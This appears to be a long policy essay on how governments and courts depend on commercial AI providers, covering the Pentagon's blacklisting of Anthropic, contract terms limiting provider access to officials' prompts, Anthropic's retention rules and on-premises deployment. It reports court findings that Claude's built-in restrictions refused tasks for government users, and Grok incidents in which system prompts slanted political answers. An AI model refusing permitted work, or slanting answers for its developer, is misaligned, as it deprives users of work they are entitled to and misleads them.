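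Axios reported that Claude was the only model from a leading AI company available on the military's classified systems at the time of the Maduro raid. A new supplier for that work would need security clearance, and the Pentagon had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic. Hegseth had other vendors to choose from, but he could not immediately replace Claude everywhere.

### What Anthropic could see and change

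The Pentagon's main argument for the designation was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Michael made this argument in a memo and also warned of hidden "backdoors". Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used its models, as Axios' *Anthropic* reports.

The government did not contradict the following evidence in Lin's court. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed a Claude model, Anthropic could not open, change or shut it down. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov contained a monitoring program that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the program could not interfere with the model. The two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

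Press coverage during the dispute had given a different impression. According to one report, Anthropic had "high visibility" into how the military used Claude. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always followed the usage policy, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. Anthropic may have based this confidence on what its partners told it. The court evidence deserves more weight than the press report because Anthropic's executives gave it in formal declarations and the government had a strong reason to challenge it.

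This evidence applies only to the way the Pentagon received Claude, not to an aide who uses an ordinary hosted chatbot. Anthropic also still had some influence under the Pentagon's arrangement. A model with no connection to its developer keeps the refusals and habits it learned in training, and the developer will train the next version.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. The court did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's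 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
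| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Lin thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the restrictions were in force. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael thought a deal was close. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. In his memo, however, Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government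 had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without such punishment, and that the dispute began only when the company refused the contract term. The appeals court agreed about the cause. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. The two courts therefore disagreed about why the government acted, and differences in the laws' wording cannot explain that part of the split.

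The rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology. Katsas focused on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. He pointed out that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Neither concern depends on remote access. Katsas also considered future versions, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. He had made the same point at the May hearing, when he said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

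The Pentagon's testing is the best answer to this concern. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work, and that Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The testers would probably notice if a new version refused to identify military targets, but they would be less likely to find a refusal that appears only in a rare situation they had not thought of. However, Lin observed that the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The concern would therefore also apply to whichever model replaced it.

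The majority held that under the 2018 law the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and it did not accuse Anthropic of bad motives. It also accepted Hegseth's choice to end the relationship completely rather than slowly investigate every contractor's use of Claude. Katsas took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

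Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

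Her reading fits the purpose of a security law better, because a supplier that states its limits in a contract gives the customer a chance to refuse them. The argument for the majority's reading is that a failed operation does the same damage whatever the supplier's motives. But the Pentagon could have avoided much of that risk by simply not buying Claude, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose another vendor. The Pentagon's contractors were a harder problem, because they had built Claude into their own products.

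In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on use by federal agencies and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with the company.

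### Pressure on the supplier

Anthropic's terms limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, but the Pentagon could do far more damage to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. A large government customer can therefore be the stronger party even when it depends on the product, though a county office has no such power over its chatbot provider.

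The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals court turned a law against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case and so has an interest in the outcome. But Henderson shared this concern, as did 38 employees of major AI companies, who told Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

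This pressure could also affect public bodies outside the dispute. Congress and the courts buy AI from the same few companies as the executive branch. Suppose a House committee uses a chatbot to investigate the Pentagon, and the chatbot's provider earns a hundred times as much from the Pentagon as from the House. The provider has a reason to avoid annoying the Pentagon, perhaps by making the model more cautious about military questions. There is no evidence that any provider has done this, but the committee would still be exposed to the risk, and its own contract with the provider might not mention it.

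### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

A government can also affect another institution's work through one of that institution's suppliers. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions applied to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and American companies that provided services to him risked penalties. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

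Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. This denial covers the court as a whole and is consistent with Khan having lost his account. Microsoft's account does not establish whether the company or the court's own staff disconnected him, or who first proposed it.

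In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German government-owned company. Khan could change his email provider quickly because he was one person with one account. Switching the whole court to new software means transferring documents, retraining staff and checking that evidence stays secure, so the court had good reason to begin before it faced a wider cut-off.

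The case concerned email, not AI, and the pressure came from the US government. Microsoft had no known interest in the prosecutor's investigations. But a court that drafted its rulings with a hosted chatbot would depend on its provider in the same way. If the provider's own government imposed sanctions that made it illegal to serve a particular judge, the provider would almost certainly comply.

### Shaping the answers

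An official will notice a refusal or a lost account but can't easily tell a slanted answer from any other. Suppose the aide with the audit bill asks a chatbot for the main arguments on each side. A model that describes the costs of audits in detail and their benefits in one vague sentence could influence the draft without stating anything false. The developer would not have to know that the aide exists, because it could give the same slant to every user, including those writing laws.

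A developer can influence a model's answers by training it, by choosing which websites it searches, or by writing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation. A change to the system prompt takes minutes and affects all users at once.

The clearest public examples involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing its system prompts. In July users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering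 questions on disputed subjects, and xAI said it had corrected this.

These incidents show that one change inside a company can alter what a chatbot tells all its users about politics. Users noticed all three, which suggests that crude changes are soon discovered. A subtler slant, such as slightly more pessimistic estimates of audit costs, might go unnoticed for much longer.

Slanted suggestions can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants' texts moved towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers in a later survey. The participants were not officials, and an experienced aide with a settled opinion on audits would probably be harder to sway. But aides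 often use chatbots for subjects they don't know well.

### Testing for a slant

A parliament could check for favouritism by asking a model the same question many times with only the company's name changed. For example, its staff could ask whether the model's own developer should have to accept outside audits, and then ask the same about a rival. If the model says yes about half the time in both versions, and each version is run n times, chance alone produces a typical gap (the standard error) of:

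√(0.5 / n)

With 200 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between them is 5 percentage points. Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice that before they rule out chance, so the test could detect a difference of 10 points. To detect a difference of 3 points, the parliament would need about 2,200 runs of each version. Software can send that many short questions cheaply.

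The test would miss a slant against regulation in general, because the model would treat both companies alike. There is also no agreed neutral answer to compare the model's answers with. Models from other developers are only a partial check, since those companies may dislike audits too. A slant can also come from the training text without anyone at the company intending it. An accidental slant would have the same effect on the bill, but it is not evidence that the company tried to influence Parliament or Congress.

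The simplest precaution is for officials to form a view before asking the chatbot, and to get the arguments on AI regulation from people as well. This takes up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for the few questions in which the developer has a direct stake.

### Grok in the Oval Office

Press reports describe an Oval Office session in which President Trump consulted Grok while Musk was present. Musk would not have needed a stored record to learn what the president asked. He could also have suggested a question or explained an answer, as any adviser could.

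The president reportedly used Grok while its owner, Elon Musk, was present, but House Democrats inferred more than that from the session. Grok's earlier problems make it reasonable to ask whether Musk's company had influenced the answers, but they are not evidence about this conversation. To establish influence, investigators would need the president's prompts, if the White House kept them, along with Grok's answers and the system prompt in use that day. They would also need some sign that the answers changed the president's decision, which would be hard to find because Musk was there and could make his case in person.

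## Contracts that restrict what the company may keep and see

A company that runs a hosted model has access to an official's text while the model processes it, regardless of the contract. But a contract can prohibit the company from keeping the text, letting staff read it, or using it for anything except answering the prompt. Together, such terms form a contractual firewall. They protect an overseer only if the company honors them or expects a breach to be discovered, so the chance of discovery matters as much as the terms themselves.

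### The clauses of a strong firewall

Suppose a competition regulator is investigating an AI company and wants to let its lawyers use that company's chatbot. A strong contract would contain nine clauses.

| Clause | What it prevents | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Officials' text reappearing in other users' answers | A later model repeats a phrase that only officials had typed |
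| No storage | Theft or later reading of old prompts | An auditor finds copies, or old prompts surface in a lawsuit |
| No human review without consent | Staff opening prompts for their own reasons | The access log contains a lookup that the regulator never approved |
| Separation from lobbying and legal staff | Use of officials' prompts against those officials | An employee talks, or the company acts on a false detail planted in a prompt |
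| Notice of subcontractors | Text reaching a company the regulator has not vetted | An unfamiliar company reports a data breach |
| Access logs for the customer | Lookups the regulator never hears about | An auditor finds entries missing from the regulator's copy |
| Audit rights | The company being the only judge of its own conduct | The company delays or refuses an inspection |
| Notice of legal demands | Disclosure the regulator had no chance to contest | The text appears in someone else's court case |
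| Penalties | A breach that earns more than it costs | The company disputes the bill |

The regulator can partly test for itself whether the company is following the training clause. Its lawyers could put an invented phrase in several prompts, such as the name of a nonexistent committee, and ask each new model about that committee. If a model's answer included details from those prompts, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but their absence would prove little, because models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data.

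Storage is harder to check, since an outsider can't tell a deleted file from a hidden one. The regulator's own network records don't help much with subcontractors either, because they show which company first receives a prompt but not where that company sends it next.

Access logs are much more useful in the customer's hands than in an auditor's. Suppose a company's staff open customers' text 10,000 times in a year, and three of those lookups are improper ones into the regulator's prompts. If an auditor checks 500 entries at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is:

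1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

To raise this chance to 90%, the auditor would have to check about 5,400 entries, and might still not recognise an improper lookup. The log for the regulator's own account may contain only 15 entries, so the regulator can ask about every one. However, a log of people opening conversations may not show when an automated system summarises those conversations.

The separation clause should cover what staff pass on as well as what they open. A safety reviewer may have a good reason to read a flagged prompt but none to mention it to the lawyer defending the company. The legal department needs its own rule, because it normally retrieves the records that a court orders the company to produce. The company could have an outside law firm with no role in the regulator's case do this instead.

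A breach of this clause might show only in the company's behaviour. The regulator could set a trap by asking the chatbot whether accepting $47 million would be defensible, when the regulator's real minimum is quite different. If the company then offered exactly $47 million, the regulator would have reason to investigate. But a careful company would avoid offering that exact figure, and a false figure in the files could mislead the regulator's own staff. A judge could hardly plant false statements about a pending case.

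Many providers already undergo general security audits, but these normally test a company's controls on a sample of cases and don't investigate whether anyone read a particular regulator's prompts. A customer without a contractual right to a specific audit depends on the company's goodwill, as Portland did when Uber refused to hand over the Greyball playbook. Companies can reasonably object to broad audit rights, because their systems hold other customers' data and because a regulator that inspected its supplier could learn things about the company that its legal powers would not entitle it to see. An independent auditor who reports only whether a breach occurred would largely solve both problems.

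Penalties need to be larger when violations are less likely to be discovered. If learning the regulator's lowest acceptable settlement is worth $20 million to the company and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must be at least $400 million to remove the expected profit. If better logs raise the chance to 50%, $40 million is enough. Commercial software terms often limit damages to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a company that had sold its chatbot for $1 would owe about $1, although it might still lose the contract and its reputation.

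### What US government buyers require

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on an agency's non-public data, or on the AI's answers, without explicit consent. The ban does not stop a company's lawyers from reading every prompt, so agencies need other terms to control access.

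The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written much more detailed terms. It circulated a draft clause in March 2026 and a heavily revised one in June, then issued the final language at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause took effect on 19 October. When *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) discussed it on 27 November, formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, had yet to follow.

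The clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature, if government data passes through the model. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This matters because providers often change their standard terms.

The most useful part for overseers may be a new definition, "Government Usage Context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. It also covers records that support a material inference about non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods, even if no single record would do so alone. Records of a regulator's sudden burst of chatbot use before it opens an investigation could well qualify. The definition closely resembles a test that Jessica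 Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a public session in July. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and letting the product work properly.

Agencies will probably need that definition to protect logs. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of the model's outputs, and a company might argue that this exclusion covers records of request times. The agency could answer that a year of those records shows which teams are busy.

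The GSA's June draft also prohibited using government data for training or commercial purposes, according to the procurement publisher Pub K Group. It would have bound the whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that this included developers who might not be party to the main contract. The final version passes the duties down only to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data, a limit Nvidia had argued for during the summer. The limit is sensible for confidentiality, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it.

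Companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also demonstrate compliance, using written assurances from its subcontractors and records of its checks on them. These duties work well for an accident that the company discovers and wants to fix, but they are much weaker against a deliberate lookup because the people involved would be reporting themselves.

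Zava recommends that buyers look for promises they can test, and praises the clause for combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. The government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety. An agency can run these tests by prompting the model, but prompting cannot show whether a company employee has read the agency's conversations.

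The clause also gives the government some influence over suppliers by letting it suspend a model at any time and assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this vague phrase to reject companies whose content they dislike. The GSA also capped contractors' liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract because of the contractor's fault.

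The GSA wrote these terms for federal purchasing. Congress and the courts may benefit from them when they buy through a GSA contract that includes the clause. Otherwise, they have to negotiate their own terms.

### Terms from a court and a state

Federal judges have set contract standards for the AI tools that litigants use. In March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado barred the parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the tool's terms prohibited the provider from training on the material, restricted its disclosure to third parties and allowed it to be deleted on request. The parties also had to keep documents proving that their tool complied, and one party had to name the tool it had used. Five days earlier, a court in Kansas had prohibited the parties in another case from uploading any documents they received from each other to public AI tools.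 Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) describes both orders.

The Colorado terms are a reasonable minimum for a judge's own chambers, where draft rulings are at least as sensitive as the parties' documents. The requirement to keep proof would be an improvement, since some chambers have no official AI policy. But the proof would consist mainly of the vendor's written promises, which don't show whether its staff kept them. The Colorado court also recognised that people without much money may be unable to afford business products with such terms. Small courts could have the same problem.

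Massachusetts gives its employees an AI assistant. After AI agents hacked outside organisations over the summer, Smith (2026), in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, asked how the state protects the information that passes through the assistant. State officials said residents' data is safe, but advocates remained concerned. Residents' data is the natural priority for a tool that handles public services, but officials' deliberation needs separate protection because a question about how the state should regulate an AI company may contain no resident's data.

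### The missing ban on lobbying and litigation

None of these buyers' main terms bans the company from using officials' prompts for lobbying or litigation. The terms mostly cover training, security and disclosure to third parties. A company's own lobbyists are not third parties, so a ban on such disclosure would not stop an engineer from forwarding them a prompt.

If a contract limits every use of the data to performing the contract, the company has a good argument that a separate ban on using it to fight a bill is unnecessary. European data protection law has a similar rule, which generally lets a company handling data for a customer use the data only on the customer's documented instructions. But that law protects only personal data, and a Commission lawyer's assessment of a legal argument may contain none.

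An explicit ban would still help when staff open a prompt for a permitted reason, such as a safety review, and remember what they read. It would also help with usage records, which the company needs for billing and may regard as its own. The clause could forbid the company to use prompts, answers or usage records in any dealings with a public authority, except to carry out the contract or obey the law. An honest company would lose almost nothing by agreeing, though its lawyers might object that it could be accused of a breach whenever it correctly guessed a regulator's position.

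### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. All customers had to accept 30 days of storage for their prompts and answers, even those who had zero-retention agreements or reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described this requirement as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements.

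Anthropic required organisations with zero retention to turn on storage and accept the terms before they could use Fable 5 through its API. Until they did, their prompts to the model returned an error. An organisation could turn storage on for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, and older models stayed on their previous terms. A court with a zero-retention agreement therefore had to choose between using the best model and keeping the protection it had negotiated.

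Anthropic introduced the rule to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as a state espionage or data extortion campaign. A hacker could also steal a regulator's login and send one harmless-looking piece of an attack in each session. In September Anthropic added that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it through stolen business accounts. When an account is stolen, monitoring also protects the customer who owns it.

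Anthropic promised that, by default, its staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled procedure, for example after software had flagged the text, and a tamper-proof log would record every access. Eligible customers could also get access logs and control their own encryption keys. These terms are among the strongest of their kind that any major AI company has published.

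In its launch announcement, quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic also promised not to use the data to train new models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". Read literally, this rules out using the data for lobbying or litigation. But the promise covers only text stored under the retention rule, and a customer would want it in the contract, not only in an announcement. One commenter in the thread was more worried about the promise to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases", because "almost" allowed Anthropic to keep some of it longer.

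Many business customers objected to the 30-day storage. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information, and that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use. Willing adds that the storage would have violated privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation doesn't ban 30-day storage outright, so the conflict was probably with particular contracts and duties.

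According to Anthropic's account of customer complaints, a bank may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them when another company starts to hold its data. Rules can also restrict who may see privileged legal material or non-public information, and Anthropic's customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. A court would have the same objection to an Anthropic employee opening a draft ruling, even for a good reason.

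On 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the text themselves under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses the text for serious misuse but sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". If attack records from a regulator's investigation set off a false alarm, the regulator's own staff could deal with it, but the regulator would still depend on Anthropic to decide what counts as suspicious.

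Customers must switch on several of these protections separately. Anthropic describes human review by the customer as the default, but it also lists fully automated review among the options a customer has to choose. An office should therefore check its settings before assuming that no one at Anthropic can open a flagged prompt.

Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default to its most capable models, contrary to Willing's headline, and extended it to Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The temporary exemption for eligible customers covers only their own internal applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 lasts only until 31 December 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, an Amazon post republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE.

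According to the same post, when other Amazon customers use Fable 5.1, Amazon stores their prompts in its own environment for human safety review and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. This separation is useful to an office investigating Anthropic because the reviewers work for a different company, but it is imperfect because Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

Both sides had a strong case. Regulators want AI companies to detect cyberattacks, but a regulator that insists on zero retention makes detection harder. Storing the data in the customer's account seems a fair compromise. However, Anthropic reached it after discussions with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that international regulators consider systemically important. Public-sector customers also took part, but a county court on its own could not have obtained the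 same terms in three months.

### Two disputes over unpublished research

No one has shown that Anthropic misused what it stored under the 30-day rule. In two other disputes in 2026, outsiders questioned whether an AI company had benefited from research people had shared with its tools. Neither dispute involved a government, but both companies had to answer a suspicion that an overseer could easily have too.

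One dispute concerns OpenAI's use of AI agents to obtain a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model.

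The other dispute is over an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found the system in DNA databases. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considers the finding much the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

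Similar results alone can't settle either case, because researchers who work on the same problem with the same published literature often reach the same answer independently. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| The model trained on the prompts | A dated list of the training data, and a search of it for the researchers' text |
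| Employees read the prompts | A complete log of who opened the researchers' conversations |
| Employees heard about the work from other people | Internal messages, and the date and reasons for starting the project |
| People steered the agents towards the answer | The agents' original instructions and every later message from staff |
| The agents found it independently | Repeated runs of the same model without any hints |

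In Buckmaster's case, the model could not have learned from the relevant prompts if OpenAI had finished it before Buckmaster typed the first one. OpenAI could prove this if it had given an outsider a digital fingerprint of the finished model at the time, which is a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. But this would not answer Buckmaster's main complaint, that people at OpenAI had heard about the work. The instructions to the agents would be better evidence on that point. If staff named the method at the start, investigators could ask where they got it. The complaint would be weaker if the agents tried many approaches before arriving at the method.

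Anthropic's two statements also don't address one part of the Copenhagen dispute, Mestre's suspicion that people guided the search. To check this, an independent reviewer would need the full record of the search, including how the agents came to look at this group of enzymes. Records of access permissions, together with a complete log, could confirm that the biology team never saw the transcripts.

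Repeating the search would also help. A reviewer could run the same version of Claude 20 times with neutral instructions and no access to anything published since. If Claude found the enzyme system in most runs, independent discovery would be easy to believe. If it failed every time, its success rate would probably be below 14% (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05), and Anthropic would have to explain the original success by luck or by a difference in the instructions.

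The companies hold almost all of this evidence, so it can be as hard for an honest company to clear itself as for a critic to prove misuse. An overseer would have even less to work with than the mathematicians and biologists, who could compare a published result with their own. If an AI company's lawyers raised the same point that worried a judge, the judge would see a good argument but no evidence of how they arrived at it.

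A contract can require the company to preserve evidence before anyone becomes suspicious. The company could keep access logs for several years, even if it deletes the prompts immediately, and deposit dated fingerprints of its training data with an independent auditor. The auditor could later search the data for text from the office's prompts. The office would have to keep its own copy of those prompts, because under zero retention the company has none to give the auditor.

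## Running the model on government-controlled computers

Under a contract, the AI company still receives an official's text and holds most of the evidence about how it used that text. A public body can avoid this by running the model on computers the company can't access. But vendors sell very different products under names like "government" or "sovereign" AI, and the protection depends on who operates the computers.

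| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who installs new versions | Who repairs faults | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's government cloud | The provider, where its terms and technology allow | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Closed model on an isolated network, run by a contractor or the vendor's staff | The operator's administrators | The operator, with copies from the developer | The operator, with the developer's help | The operator or the public body |
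| Closed model on an isolated network, run by the public body | The body's administrators | The body, with copies from the developer | The body, with the developer's help | The body |
| Open-weight model on the body's own machines | The body's administrators | The body | The body or a firm it hires | The body |

### A provider's government cloud

A government cloud is a separate part of a commercial cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps its GovCloud regions in the United States and has US citizens operate them. AWS says that neither its own operators nor the model developer's can access prompts or answers while the model is processing them. It relies partly on protected hardware to prevent this access.

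The promise has exceptions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may scan automatically for misuse and, in limited circumstances, store or review prompts and answers. The promise and this policy can both be true if the review happens later, on a stored copy. The rules also vary by model and region, so a court would need to check the terms for the model it uses.

Troubleshooting can expose a little more. AWS says that when a customer asks it to investigate a fault, some metadata about custom models and reserved computing capacity may leave GovCloud. If that metadata includes model names, and a regulator has named its model after an unannounced investigation, the name could reveal the investigation.

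A government cloud helps an office investigating a developer that is not also the host. It helps much less when the office is investigating Amazon, which installs the updates, repairs the faults and can suspend the service.

### Closed models on isolated networks

A developer can also deliver a closed model to a network it doesn't control. Google made an air-gapped version of Gemini generally available on 27 August 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). It runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can install in their own data centres. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version, according to DataCentreNews UK. Google also offers a connected version. Both are "on-premises" because they run on the customer's hardware, but the connected version keeps a link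 to Google, which manages its software.

Google employees may operate even an air-gapped system. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* distinguish customers who have Google operate the system from those who don't. An air gap keeps prompts from reaching Google's network, but it doesn't stop an on-site administrator from reading them. A customer that has Google operate the system therefore still depends on rules about what Google's staff may open.

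Customers who do without Google's operators receive copies of new versions during their subscription and have to install them. They can delay an update, but this may leave them with less legal protection. Google normally protects customers against claims that its software infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against claims that arise from using versions it no longer supports. A ministry that kept an old model because it had tested that version thoroughly might have to fight such a claim alone.

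Singapore was among the first governments to adopt this product. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three of its agencies as early users: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. In Google's launch announcement, the Centre's deputy chief executive, Loh Chee Kin, said the Centre had helped plan the air-gapped product and test its installation, and wanted to build AI agents for national security work. The announcement is good evidence that a government can get a leading closed model onto an isolated network, but weaker evidence of how well the arrangement works day to day, because Google was advertising the product and the agencies were mostly describing plans.

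Claude in the Pentagon's systems is the better-documented case, because a court found that Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model, or shut it down.

### Open-weight models on the body's own machines

A public body that downloads an open-weight model receives its parameters and can run it without any link to the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the body can also keep using that version if the developer later changes the terms for newer ones. The developer cannot shut the model off, but it also has no duty to help when something breaks.

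In Portugal, a hosted government chatbot can be compared directly with a local one. The government's gov.pt website has had a chatbot since January 2025 that explains more than 2,300 public services, and a large technology company runs it. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival chatbot that the researchers built with the state agency responsible for gov.pt. They run it on their own machines at the University of Lisbon and have opened it to the public.

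Their model, Gervásio 70B, is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that they trained further on Portuguese. When someone asks a question, the software searches a copy of the gov.pt pages and gives the model up to three relevant documents along with the question. The researchers wrote 146 short questions and a wordier version of each, then had another model score each answer from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched the expected one.

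| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local 70-billion model with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local 70-billion model without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local 8-billion model with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The two leading systems were about equal. Llama 3.3 scored the answers, and because the researchers had built Gervásio from it, it may have favoured answers phrased in its own way. A bigger limitation for overseers is that the systems were tested on looking up how to apply for housing, which is much easier than finding the weak clause in an audit bill. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the systems would do the harder task.

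Switzerland has gone further and produced its own model. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If a parliament suspected that a model like this was biased towards the AI industry, it could have someone look for the cause in the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't release.

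### What the developer still decides

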